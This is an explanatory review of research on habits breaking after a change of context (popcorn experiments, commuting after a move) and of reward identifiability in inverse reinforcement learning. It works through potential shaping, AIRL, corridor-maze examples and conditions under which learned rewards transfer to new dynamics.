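Neal and colleagues conclude that habitual eaters in the cinema ate equal amounts of fresh and stale popcorn. The estimate is too imprecise to show this, because its margin of error includes a drop of about 23 points, the same as in the meeting room. The test of the whole pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.043), but part of the pattern came from people with weak habits, who cared less about staleness in the meeting room than in the cinema. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to a room, only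 to fresh or stale popcorn.

Their second experiment kept all 89 participants in the cinema. A handle on the box occupied one hand, so some people ate with their usual hand and others with their other hand. People with strong habits ate no less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh when they used their usual hand, but 13 points less when they used the other, though this result was marginal (p = 0.063).

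This experiment helps assess another explanation of the first experiment's result. Regular popcorn eaters may want popcorn as part of an evening out, which would give them a reason to eat even bad popcorn at the cinema but not in a meeting room. Consistent with this, they were more inclined than others to choose abstract descriptions of eating it, such as "part of the movie experience". But the evening out is the same whichever hand they use, so that preference would not explain why they were fussier when they ate with the hand they don't normally use.

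### Two hypotheses about a new address

According to the *habit discontinuity hypothesis*, a change of context disrupts people's habits and makes them more likely, for a time, to think about what they do. According to the *self-activation hypothesis*, the values that are part of a person's self-image are more likely to guide her behaviour when something activates them. "Values" here means principles she cares about, such as protecting the environment, not the value function. Verplanken, Walker and colleagues (2008) combined the two hypotheses in *Context change and travel mode choice*, predicting that people who had just moved would reconsider their routines and act more on the values that mattered to them.

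They surveyed 433 employees of an English university about their commute, their concern for the environment and how long they had lived at their address. Environmentally concerned employees who had moved within the past year drove to work less often than unconcerned colleagues. They also drove less often than colleagues who were just as concerned but had not recently moved, as the combined hypothesis predicts. The researchers say the twelve-month cut-off was arbitrary.

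Thomas, Poortinga and Sautkina (2016), in *Habit Discontinuity, Self-Activation, and the Diminishing Influence of Context Change*, tested the idea on 18,053 commuters in Understanding Society, a UK household survey. They compared people who drove to work alone with everyone else, and measured environmental attitudes with nine statements that people accepted or rejected. The table gives the estimated probability of commuting by car, adjusted for age, sex, income, social class and whether the person lived in a rural area. "Weak" and "strong" mean one standard deviation below and above the average attitude.

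| Time at current address | All commuters | Weak environmental attitudes | Strong environmental attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 54% | 60% | 47% |
| 12 months | 60% | 63% | 55% |
| 10 years | 64% | 66% | 61% |

The gap between the two attitude groups shrinks from 13 percentage points after a month to 8 after a year and 5 after ten years. If attitudes show what people want, a learner would find out more about those wants from the first months in a new home than from the tenth year.

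The timing is less certain than the table suggests. Thomas and colleagues used the logarithm of time in their model, which assumes a rapid early change followed by a slower one. Each person appears only once in the data, so the fading effect comes from comparing recent movers with long-settled people. People with weak environmental attitudes also drove less just after a move, which self-activation doesn't explain. Some of them may have moved to be nearer work.

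### Plans, prices and who moves

Haggar, Whitmarsh and Skippon (2019), in *Habit Discontinuity and Student Travel Mode Choice*, surveyed 250 British students in May or June and again in the autumn. Between the two surveys, 153 of them changed their term-time home. Movers who also changed how they travelled came to find the new way more automatic and, in some cases, the old way less so.

Students' plans, before the summer, to walk or cycle accounted for the whole link between moving and a change in walking or cycling. The researchers found no sign that movers with particular values changed more than others. Environmental concern predicted plans to walk or cycle both among movers and among students who stayed put. This suggests that moving let students carry out plans they already had, rather than activating their values. The evidence against self-activation is weak, though, because the sample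 fell short of its target and 73 per cent of the students already walked or cycled.

Three-quarters of the movers had also agreed a tenancy before they answered the first questionnaire. They knew where they were going to live, so a plan to walk may simply have meant that the new house was well placed for walking. Haggar and colleagues adjusted for the change in straight-line distance to the university, but still regard distance as an important rival explanation. Hills, bus routes and parking could matter too.

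People who move also differ from people who stay. Sometimes their travel changes before they move. In *Does experiencing driving-related challenges increase older adults' likelihood of entering senior living communities?*, older Americans who still drove were the least likely to relocate. Comparing them with those who had moved could make it look as if the move ended a driving habit that had ended earlier. Wood and colleagues checked for a similar problem among their transfer students and found that those who wanted to break a strong habit were not consistently more likely to end up in new circumstances. But students with strong exercise habits tended to find the same kind of place to exercise again, so the students whose habits would have been most disrupted by a change of cues also tended to avoid one.

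An office relocation avoids part of this problem, since the employer usually decides where the office goes. Walker, Thomas and Verplanken (2015), in *Old habits die hard*, measured the travel habits of staff at the charity WWF UK before their office moved, then one week and four weeks after. They report that habits weakened even among staff who kept travelling the same way. Among those who switched, the old habit faded gradually while the new one grew, so the first journeys after a move may still partly reflect the old routine.

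Experimenters can also vary a habit's cues without moving anyone. Stojanovic, Grund and Fries (2022), in *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment*, had 95 students build a study habit over six weeks. They told one group to study at the same time and place each day and the other to keep changing both. Studying felt more automatic when the context was more stable. This supports the idea that habits depend on their surroundings, though it concerns how habits form, not how they break.

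### What people say they value

The evidence for self-activation relies on people's reports of their own values, and habits can distort those reports. *Pro-environmental habits* (Linder, Giusti and colleagues, 2021) reviews research in which people explained automatic behaviour with reasons that fitted their current values and goals. When Neal and colleagues asked 22 people why they ate popcorn at the cinema, 17 said that it tasted good or gave a similar answer, but in the experiments taste had little effect on the most habitual eaters.

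A commuter who began taking the bus because her new home is next to a stop might therefore come to describe herself as an environmentalist. Understanding Society measured attitudes and travel in the same wave of interviews, so its data can't show whether environmental concern led to the bus journeys or followed from them. Haggar and colleagues measured values before the move, which made it less likely that they would mistake an effect of travel for its cause, and they found no effect of values.

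In *The inclusion of habits in the stage model of self-regulated behavior change*, Whittle, Nash and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in the UK who ate red meat. Those who had been through a major life event had stronger intentions to eat less of it, but were less likely to have reached the later stages of changing their behavior. Whittle and colleagues describe self-activation as understudied, with mixed results so far.

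### Reading a record that spans a move

A small calculation shows what a learner can and can't get from behaviour before and after a move. Suppose a commuter's habit puts her in the car on a share h of mornings. On the others she thinks about it, and drives with probability c. Overall, she drives on a share of mornings equal to

P(drive) = h + (1 − h)c.

Suppose h is 0.8 and c is 0.5 at her old address, so that she drives on 90 per cent of mornings. The move breaks her habit, so h falls to 0 and she drives on 50 per cent of mornings. A second commuter never had a habit. She chose to drive on 90 per cent of mornings because her old house was far from any bus stop, and she now lives beside one and drives on 50 per cent. The two records are identical, but if both women moved back and thought about each journey, the first would drive on 50 per cent of mornings and the second on 90 per cent.

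To distinguish them, the learner needs to know what else the move changed. If the new home is as far from work and as well served by buses as the old one, habit is the more likely explanation. A price change at the same address would be a useful comparison. Wood and colleagues cite a study in which a prepaid bus pass made students view taking the bus more favourably and changed how often they rode it, although nobody had moved. Even then, c shows only what a commuter chooses at the prices and distances she faces. Formal methods that combine observations from several settings usually need the dynamics of each, which a log of car journeys doesn't contain.

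If the cyclist keeps up an activity after its usual cues have gone, that is evidence against pure habit. But some cues may remain after the move, such as a bicycle in the hall at eight o'clock, and still trigger the old routine. If she stops, the learner should be slower to draw a conclusion, because she may have lost a habit, found the activity harder or more expensive, or carried out a plan she made months earlier. A household robot that moves with her should treat her first months of commuting from the new address as better evidence of what she now intends than her years at the old one.

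## A maze whose wall moves: learning a reward from one setting

Researchers who work with simulated mazes and robots have far more information than a log of a commuter's journeys provides. They can run the setting as often as they like, train an expert on a reward function they wrote, and compare that function with the one the learner infers. Their experts also have no habits. Even then, behaviour in a single setting does not determine the reward function.

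The crudest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. A learner can rule it out by assuming that an agent with nothing to gain would act at random. Learning the true reward multiplied by ten is harmless, because optimal behaviour is the same under both in every setting. Researchers call a reward function *identifiable* if the available observations determine it except for differences that never affect behaviour. Differences cause problems when they don't affect behaviour in the setting the learner saw but do affect it in another.

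### Payments that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what one can add to a reward function without changing the best policy. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace the reward r with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is *potential shaping*. At each step the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Over a journey through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

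[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The agent loses on leaving s₁ what it gained on entering, and the same is true of every later state. The discount factor shrinks the last term towards zero as the journey gets longer, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. This amount is the same for every journey from the same starting point, so adding it doesn't change their ranking.

Engineers add such rewards on purpose, to speed up learning by crediting an agent for partial progress. Ng and colleagues give ways to build potentials from the distance to a goal or from subgoals. Added rewards that don't come from a potential are risky. If a robot earns a point for each step towards the goal and loses nothing for stepping back, it can collect points forever by walking back and forth. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" to rewards of this kind. They also prove that, apart from rescaling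 the reward, potential shaping is the only addition that is safe without further assumptions about the setting.

The same result limits what a learner can infer about an expert's reward from behaviour. Experts with rewards r and r′ act identically, whatever Φ is, so no number of demonstrations in that setting can reveal which of the two rewards an expert has.

### Two corridors

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 stands at a junction, S. If it goes left, it reaches a corridor, L, and then the goal, where it earns a reward of 1 on arrival and the journey ends. If it goes right, it reaches a dead end, R, and must return to S. No other step earns anything. The goal is one step from L, two from S and three from R, so V(L) = 1, V(S) = 0.9 and V(R) = 0.81.

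The *advantage* of an action is how much better or worse it is than the best the agent could do from the same state:

A(s, a) = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

| Step | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Left from S to L | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Right from S to R | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 |
| On from L to the goal | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Back from R to S | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 |

The advantage is the true reward after potential shaping, with the value function as the potential. A learner that stores these advantages as rewards will do well in this maze. It goes left because the advantage of going right is −0.171, so its behaviour matches the expert's.

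Now the wall moves from the right corridor to the far end of the left one, so that L leads back to S and R leads to the goal. The learner still scores left at 0 and right at −0.171, so it goes left, returns from the dead end, and goes left again forever. A learner that had stored a reward of 1 on the goal would go right, because going right at once is worth 0.9 and trying the left corridor first is worth only 0.729. The household robot that stored a 3 for bicycles had also recorded an advantage. Rewards that learners fit to people's choices between options can similarly absorb the value function.

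The potential by itself does no harm here. If the learner had kept the full shaped reward, with Φ(s′) attached to whichever state the agent actually reaches, it would still favor going right in the altered maze. Going right gives a reward of −0.171, then 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 at the goal, which is worth 0.171 after discounting, so the total is 0. Going left forever gives −0.19 on each return from L, for a total of −0.9. The difference is 0.9, the same as under the true reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove more generally, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that under any dynamics, shaping shifts the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, provided the discount factor stays the same. The learner in the corridors failed because it attached the score to the action "right", and so recorded where that action used to lead.

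### Separating the reward from the value function

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to build a learner that avoids this mistake. Their method, usually called AIRL, assumes the expert prefers better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. The expert chooses an action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. This total includes a small bonus for acting unpredictably, so the numbers would differ somewhat from those in the corridors.

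The learner trains two things against each other. One is a policy, which at first moves at random. The other is a *discriminator*, which looks at single steps and estimates the probability that each came from the expert:

D = exp f / (exp f + π(a | s)).

Here π is the learner's current policy and f is a score that the discriminator adjusts to fit the data. The policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s) and is high for steps that look like the expert's. The discriminator trains again on the improved policy, and the cycle repeats.

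If training succeeds, the policy matches the expert and the discriminator can only guess. D is then ½ everywhere, so exp f must equal π(a | s). This makes the score f the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which is the advantage under the assumed model of the expert. A discriminator that may use any f therefore learns the advantage, which is what failed in the corridors.

Fu and colleagues restrict f to the form

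f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The term g represents the reward and may depend only on the current state, while h is meant to absorb any reward shaping. If the true reward depends only on the state, each action has only one possible result, and the dynamics meet a further condition, then g provably settles on the true reward plus a constant, and h on the value function plus a constant. The learner can then discard h and use g to train a new policy in a new setting.

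The theory behind the restriction uses the concept of a *disentangled* reward, one that gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in some set. The paper's first theorem applies when the true reward is state-only and the dynamics satisfy a *decomposability condition*. Under those conditions, any state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. Conversely, by the second theorem, a reward that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics must be state-only.

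The proof of the converse uses a small loop much like the corridors. From S an agent can go to A or B, and it earns 1 on returning from A and loses 1 on returning from B. A learner could equally well reward the action that leads to A and penalise the action that leads to B. If the two actions then swap destinations, that learner will keep going to B forever, losing 1 each time. The proof therefore works for rewards attached to actions, but the theorem as stated is too strong. A shaped reward that tracks the state actually reached isn't state-only, yet it still transfers, as the corridor calculation showed.

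### What the decomposability condition rules out

Restricting the reward to states is not enough. In the original corridors, suppose a learner infers that the agent wants to be in L, and assigns a reward of 0.9 for arriving there and nothing for reaching the goal. Going left from S is then worth 0.9, and going right first is worth 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729. These values match those under the true reward, so the wrong reward predicts the expert's choices perfectly, including how often the expert goes right by mistake. Once the wall moves, an agent with this reward shuttles between S and L forever, collecting 0.9 on each visit to L.

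The learner has mistaken a means for an end. Nothing in the original maze could have corrected this mistake, because the only way to the goal was through L. Formally, the wrong reward is the true reward shaped with a potential of 1 at L and 0 elsewhere. In that maze, every entry to L came from S and every exit led to the goal, so the learner could write the whole shaping term as a reward for being in certain places.

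The decomposability condition excludes such cases. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if both are linked to a third state. The condition requires every state to be linked to every other. In the corridors, only L and R are linked, because S can lead to either. Fu and colleagues note that letting the agent stay where it is can add the missing links, and it would do so here. An agent that wanted to be in L could then wait there, while one that wanted the goal would usually walk on, so their behavior would no longer look the same.

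Their proof that this is sufficient works when each action has one certain result. Two states that the agent can choose between must then have the same potential, because the expert's choice would otherwise reveal any difference. When results are random, the expert's choices constrain only the average potential of the states each action might lead to. For example, suppose every button in a maze sends the agent to a random square. All the squares are linked, but the choice of button makes no difference, so the expert's behaviour is consistent with any state-only reward.

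### The moved wall and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tried AIRL on small random settings with 16 states and 4 actions, where acting from one state gave a reward of 1. With a state-only reward, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When they let the reward depend on actions too, AIRL recovered a shaped version of the true reward.

Their larger tests used two simulated tasks. In one, a point moves through a small maze to a target. A wall forces it to go round on the left during training and on the right during the test. In the other, a four-legged robot called the ant learns to run forwards, and the researchers then shrink and disable its two front legs. In both tasks, the learner infers a reward in the original setting, and the researchers use that reward to train a new policy in the altered setting.

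They compared AIRL with two earlier methods. GAN-GCL also learns a reward, but its discriminator evaluates whole journeys instead of single steps. GAIL learns only a policy, which they moved to the new setting unchanged. The last row of the table shows results for TRPO, a standard training algorithm, using the true reward directly. Scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | What the learned reward may depend on | Maze with moved wall | Disabled ant |
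|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy moved unchanged | No reward learned | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO | True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL scored within 0.4 of what the true reward achieved. The version that could reward actions did slightly worse than the copied policy because it had learned to favour the old route, which the wall now blocked. The ant trained on the state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the healthy ant had run sideways. The ant did not move forward with any other learned reward or with the copied policy.

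The two AIRL rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in what the reward may depend on. The state-only version of GAN-GCL also failed, but that method had learned poorly even in the original tasks, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of restricting the reward to the state.

On the ant, the best learned reward achieved about 41 per cent of the score that TRPO reached with the true one. Later teams had mixed success in repeating the result. *f-IRL* (2020), which presents a rival method, reports that its run of AIRL on the same disabled ant did not match the published score. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) obtained −8.07 in the maze and 175.51 on a crippled ant with state-only AIRL, both slightly better than the original figures. With action-dependent rewards, AIRL scored −19.28 and 46.12. Restricting the reward to states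 still helped a great deal in these tests, though action-dependent rewards did not fail as completely as they had in 2017.

Some of the difficulty comes from the training process, not from shaping. By the end of training, the discriminator has long been comparing the expert with a policy that is nearly as good, and it may no longer score a bad one accurately. A fresh policy in a new setting starts out bad, so it can get misleading rewards early on, when accurate rewards matter most. Fu and colleagues had noticed this problem, and also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) treats it as a second cause of poor transfer, alongside shaping, and builds the reward from many discriminators saved during training.

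### Rewards that belong to actions

The theorem also requires the true reward to be state-only, meaning that it depends only on the state, and people's preferences often depend on their actions too. The thrifty cyclist loses 1 unit of reward for each pound she spends and 1 for each ride. A state-only learner could represent her liking for having money but not her dislike of pedalling. If the car park cut its fee from £4 to 50p, she would drive, but the learner would predict that she would ride. An engineer could add tiredness to the state description, but only after realising that it matters to her.

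The restriction can worsen results in robots too. When Fu and colleagues tested imitation with no change of setting on a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 if the reward could depend on actions and 891.9 if it could not. They used the unrestricted version for imitation and the restricted one for transfer. Choosing between them this way requires knowing in advance whether the setting will change.

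Luo and colleagues consider the state-only assumption too strict and try to do without it. Their learner compresses the state and the action into two codes, which are trained to contain as little information as possible about the next state. The discriminator receives only these codes. If they don't show where an action leads, the discriminator can't reward the action for leading there, but it can still penalise effort. In four simulated robot tasks with altered dynamics, the learned rewards agreed better with the true ones than those of competing methods, and policies trained on the learned rewards scored higher. However, the codes can't discard all predictive information without also losing facts about the present state that the reward depends on, because the present state is usually a good guide to the next.

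### Why one setting can't guarantee transfer

Skalse and Abate ask what a learner could conclude with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the reward. They consider three standard models of the observed person or agent. An optimal agent always takes a best action. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent is more likely to take an action the more reward it can expect from taking it and then acting optimally. The third agent, the kind AIRL assumes, values acting unpredictably as well as reward.

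If the agent fits one of the two noisy models, its behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average the same. Neither change matters as long as the setting doesn't change, since the learned reward still ranks all policies correctly there. For an optimal agent the reward is more ambiguous, but the learner can still recover the best policies in that setting.

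This assurance no longer holds if the dynamics change. Skalse and Abate give the example of a grid on which an agent can move in four directions. During training the floor is slippery. An agent that steps right ends up to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability ⅓, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any movement to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any movement to the left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for movements to the left. On the slippery floor a step to the right averages 1 under both, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, and steps up or down average 0, so no behaviour there could show which reward the agent has. On a dry floor, where the agent always goes where it steps, it would go right under the first reward and left under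 the second.

They prove that all three models have this problem whenever the new dynamics differ from the old, even slightly and in a single state. They measure the distance between two rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, by comparing how the rewards rank policies. Some pairs of rewards that fit the observed behaviour are the maximum distance of 1 apart under the new dynamics. This worst case doesn't depend on how much the dynamics change, because the rewards that the learner can't distinguish include ones with arbitrarily large amounts of reward moved around.

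Changing the discount factor causes the same trouble through potential shaping. Suppose an agent can go from a first state to a third directly or by way of a second, and we add 90 to the reward for the step into the second state and subtract 100 from the reward for the step out of it. At a discount factor of 0.9 the two changes cancel, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. At 0.8 the detour gains 10, and at 0.95 it loses 5. With larger changes, the difference can outweigh everything the agent cares about. A robot that learned from a fairly impatient person and then planned further ahead on her behalf could go wrong in this way, even in the same house.

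These theorems are consistent with the guarantee of Fu and colleagues, which assumes that the true reward depends only on the state. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards can help, as long as the true reward is among those allowed and the learner always picks one of them. If rewards may depend on the state and action but not on the result, no redistribution between results is possible and their theorem about new dynamics no longer applies. A reward of this type can still fail, as the advantages did in the corridors. Skalse and Abate explain that shaping and redistribution can combine into a change that fits within the restriction, although neither would fit alone.

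### Settings drawn at random

Worst cases may be rare. Skalse and Abate suggest that a learner that prefers simple rewards may, with high probability, come close to the true reward if true rewards tend to be simple. Such a learner would probably reject the second reward on the slippery floor because it looks contrived beside the first. The preference for simplicity would help less in the corridors, where a reward for reaching L is as simple as a reward for reaching the goal.

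Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that state-only rewards should nearly always transfer in large settings. They replace the decomposability condition, which they find too restrictive and hard to check, with one about a matrix P. Its entries give the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the optimal policy. For a discount factor close to 1, they claim, the learner finds the true reward up to a constant if

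rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states and I is the identity matrix. They then suppose that nobody knows P and draw its entries at random. Using results from random matrix theory, they show that as the number of states grows, P − I has one singular value of exactly 0 and the rest close to 1. The condition then holds with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states gave the same picture, and so did versions with a few barriers, although the singular values drifted away from 1 as the barriers widened.

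The corridors show a gap in the argument. Every state there eventually leads to the goal under the best policy, which is enough to satisfy the rank condition, but the misplaced reward on L still fits perfectly and fails when the wall moves. P describes only how the agent moves on average, while an expert's behaviour is evidence about its reward only where it could have chosen an action with different results. The conclusion is still plausible for the random settings that Zhang and colleagues consider. If each action's results are drawn at random, two actions in the same state will almost always lead to different mixtures of states, which is enough to determine a state-only reward. This may be why AIRL recovered the true reward in the random 16-state settings, where almost any state can follow any other in one step. In mazes and on journeys to work, however, an agent can reach most places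 only by passing through others, so a learner can easily mistake a place on the way for the destination.

Zhang and colleagues infer from their analysis that poor transfer comes mainly from the algorithms that train the policies. They recommend PPO, which learns only from the current policy's experience, for inferring the reward, because reusing old experience makes that stage unstable. They recommend SAC, which does reuse old experience, for training in the new setting, because it needs less data. They tested the combination on the original two tasks, on mazes with more complicated walls and on an ant with legs twice as long, and report large improvements. Some of the gap on the disabled ant may therefore have come from the training algorithm. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used the same combination with rewards saved at six points late in training, and performance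 in the new setting stayed good with all of them. The ant's reward took about 9 million steps to learn, compared with 4 million for the maze.

Better training can't help a learner choose between two rewards that fit its data equally well. To tell whether the agent in the corridors wants to be in L or at the goal, the learner needs to see what the same agent does after the wall moves.

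## Watching the same person in several settings

Moving the wall in the corridors gives the learner the evidence it lacked. In the original maze, the stored advantages and a reward for being in the left corridor, L, each predicted the agent's choices as well as a reward for the goal did. Once the right corridor, R, leads to the goal instead, both still predict that the agent will go left at the junction, S. An agent that wants the goal goes right, so seeing it go right once rules out both.

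Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much a learner could find out if it chose the settings itself. They distinguish two reasons why behaviour may fail to determine a reward function. *Representational* unidentifiability arises because the same incentives can be written in different ways. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, which are the same numbers after subtracting 1 and dividing by 3. No experiment can tell these lists apart, but a learner doesn't need to, because the difference doesn't affect behaviour. *Experimental* unidentifiability arises when two reward functions fit everything the agent has done so far but would make it behave differently in another setting, as in the corridors.

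Amin and Singh consider only rewards that depend on the state. They rescale each reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, and prove that any two functions that still differ would produce different behaviour in some setting. An experimenter with enough freedom to choose the settings can therefore remove all the experimental ambiguity.

### How each observation narrows the possible rewards

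If an agent behaves optimally, no other action in any state would have been better than the one it took. For a reward that depends only on the state, this gives a set of linear inequalities:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R lists the reward for each state, P_a holds the transition probabilities under action a, P_π holds those under the agent's policy, and I is the identity matrix. The inequalities, together with upper and lower limits on the rewards, define a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces. Each additional setting gives another polytope, and the true reward must lie where they all overlap.

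The corridors give a version small enough to work through. Suppose the agent gets 1 for arriving at the goal, x for arriving in L, y for arriving in R and nothing at S. In the original maze, going left is worth x + 0.9, and trying the right corridor first is worth y + 0.81(x + 0.9). The agent goes left, so

y ≤ 0.19x + 0.171.

This puts no upper limit on x, so the agent might love the left corridor. In the altered maze the corridors swap roles, and an agent that goes right must have

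x ≤ 0.19y + 0.171.

Both conditions can hold only if x and y are each at most 0.211, so neither corridor is worth more than about a fifth as much to the agent as the goal. The agent may still like the corridors slightly or dislike them, and the learner would need to watch the agent in other mazes to find out.

### Choosing the settings

Amin and Singh first imagine an experimenter who can make any action lead to any state. The experimenter pairs up the states and, in each pair, lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state. The agent's choice shows which state it prefers. One experiment can test all the pairs and eliminate half the candidates for the best state, so about seven experiments are enough to find the best of 100 states. The same procedure finds the worst.

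The experimenter then offers the agent a gamble in every remaining state. The agent can stay there forever, or accept a probability α of ending up in the worst state forever and a probability 1 − α of ending up in the best. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each experiment halves the range of possible indifference points for every state at once. With 100 states, about 20 experiments determine every reward to within 0.01. In general, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

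Nobody can rearrange a person's life like this, and Amin and Singh call the assumption unrealistic. In their second version, the experimenter chooses from a fixed set of settings, each time picking the one with the largest guaranteed reduction in the volume of possible rewards. A setting never removes more volume after other observations than before them. Amin and Singh use this property to prove that this greedy rule is close to the best possible plan. It needs at most n ln(V/ε) settings to come within ε of what the best plan guarantees with n, where V is the starting volume.

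The researchers tested the greedy rule on a simulated agent in a grid of 100 squares, where the experimenter could only build walls, much like a psychologist studying a mouse in a cage. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The learner saw the agent's whole policy in each maze, and the researchers measured the largest error in its estimate of any square's reward. With one maze, the best of many attempts was wrong by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule had reduced the error to 0.27, while the better of two ways of drawing mazes at random had reduced it to 0.97. An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the small rewards, so a learner could mistake a square with a small reward for an empty one.

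### When two settings are different enough

A perfectly optimal agent reveals only which action is best. An agent that sometimes takes worse actions, and takes them less often the worse they are, also reveals by how much. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this extra information to say exactly when two settings determine a reward. Their agents are of the kind that AIRL assumes, which value acting unpredictably as well as reward. If such an agent follows policy π, its reward must have the form

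r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where λ measures how much it values unpredictability, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and v is its value function. The learner knows π but not v. Any v gives a reward that fits, which leaves one free number for each state.

Now suppose the learner watches agents with the same reward in two settings, or the same agent twice. The formula must give the same r(s, a) in both. This provides one equation for each combination of state and action, and the unknowns are the two value functions, or 2|S| numbers, where |S| is the number of states. Put the coefficients of these equations in a matrix, with the row for state s and action a built from the dynamics and discount factors of both settings. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

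rank = 2|S| − 1.

The 1 accounts for adding a constant to the reward, which never affects behaviour. Two settings are "different enough" in this sense if no other change to the reward would leave behaviour the same in both. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch found an equivalent condition in 2021, but in a form that is hard to check.

The settings don't have to differ much. Rolland and colleagues built a grid of 100 squares in which the agent sometimes slips to a random neighbouring square. Watching the agent at slip probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 was enough to recover its reward. Watching two agents with the same reward but different discount factors was also enough, even though the grid stayed the same.

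The two corridor mazes fail the test. With the goal counted as a fourth state, they give only five distinct equations for eight unknowns, because the agent has a real choice only at S. The learner could subtract 0.9 from the reward for choosing "left" at S and add 1 to the reward for leaving L. These changes cancel because "left" leads to L in both mazes. They would not cancel if the junction were rebuilt so that "left" led to R.

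A learner that will never meet such a junction can ignore this ambiguity. If both corridors led to the goal, any reward that fits the two observed mazes would still produce the right behaviour. Rolland and colleagues give a weaker rank test for this situation. Observing two settings is enough to find a reward that works in a third if watching an agent in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward.

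### Things the person cannot influence

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many settings we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable if the state includes an *exogenous variable*, one that changes over time regardless of what the agent does. Their examples include weather, customer demand and stock prices.

A learner that watches the cyclist on wet and dry mornings can learn whether she would rather ride or drive in the rain. But it can't learn how much she minds the rain itself, because adding 5 to her reward on every wet day would change none of her choices. A robot can fetch her bicycle without this information, but an assistant would need it to advise her on whether to take a job in a rainier city.

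The researchers confirmed in simulation that a learner can often transfer a reward to a new setting without having fully identified it. In a grid with changing winds, four agents facing different wind patterns revealed as much about the reward as such agents could, and the learned reward then gave the best policy under a wind pattern that none of them had faced. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, the matrix had rank 552, below the 799 required for full identification, yet the reward learned at two low levels of economic volatility still worked at a much higher one. When the researchers told the learner that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment, it recovered the weights exactly.

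### Nearly identical settings and limited data

The rank test assumes that the learner knows each agent's policy perfectly, which is a weakness in practice. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly the test can mislead a learner that has only a limited number of demonstrations. In its example, an agent moves between two states and wants to be in one of them. The agent's actions have no effect in one setting and a very small effect, β, in another. This pair of settings passes the rank test for any β above zero. But if β is tiny, the agent acts almost at random in both settings, and a learner could conclude that it wants to be in the other state without noticeably contradicting the data. Acting on that conclusion would lead to poor results in a third setting where actions matter.

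They replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. In each setting, some changes to the reward leave behaviour unchanged, so the rewards that fit an agent's behaviour there can be pictured as points on a line. With two settings, the true reward lies where the two lines cross. A reward close to both lines must be close to the true one if the lines cross at a wide angle, but it can be far away if they are almost parallel. In higher dimensions there are several such angles, called *principal angles*. The smallest is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour in any setting, so the relevant angle, θ, is the second smallest.

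Suppose that under the learned reward, both observed agents come within ε̂ of the best possible performance. A policy trained on that reward for any new dynamics will then fall short of the best performance under the true reward by at most

ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ/2)],

where η and σ depend on the size of the problem and the noise in the agents' choices. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

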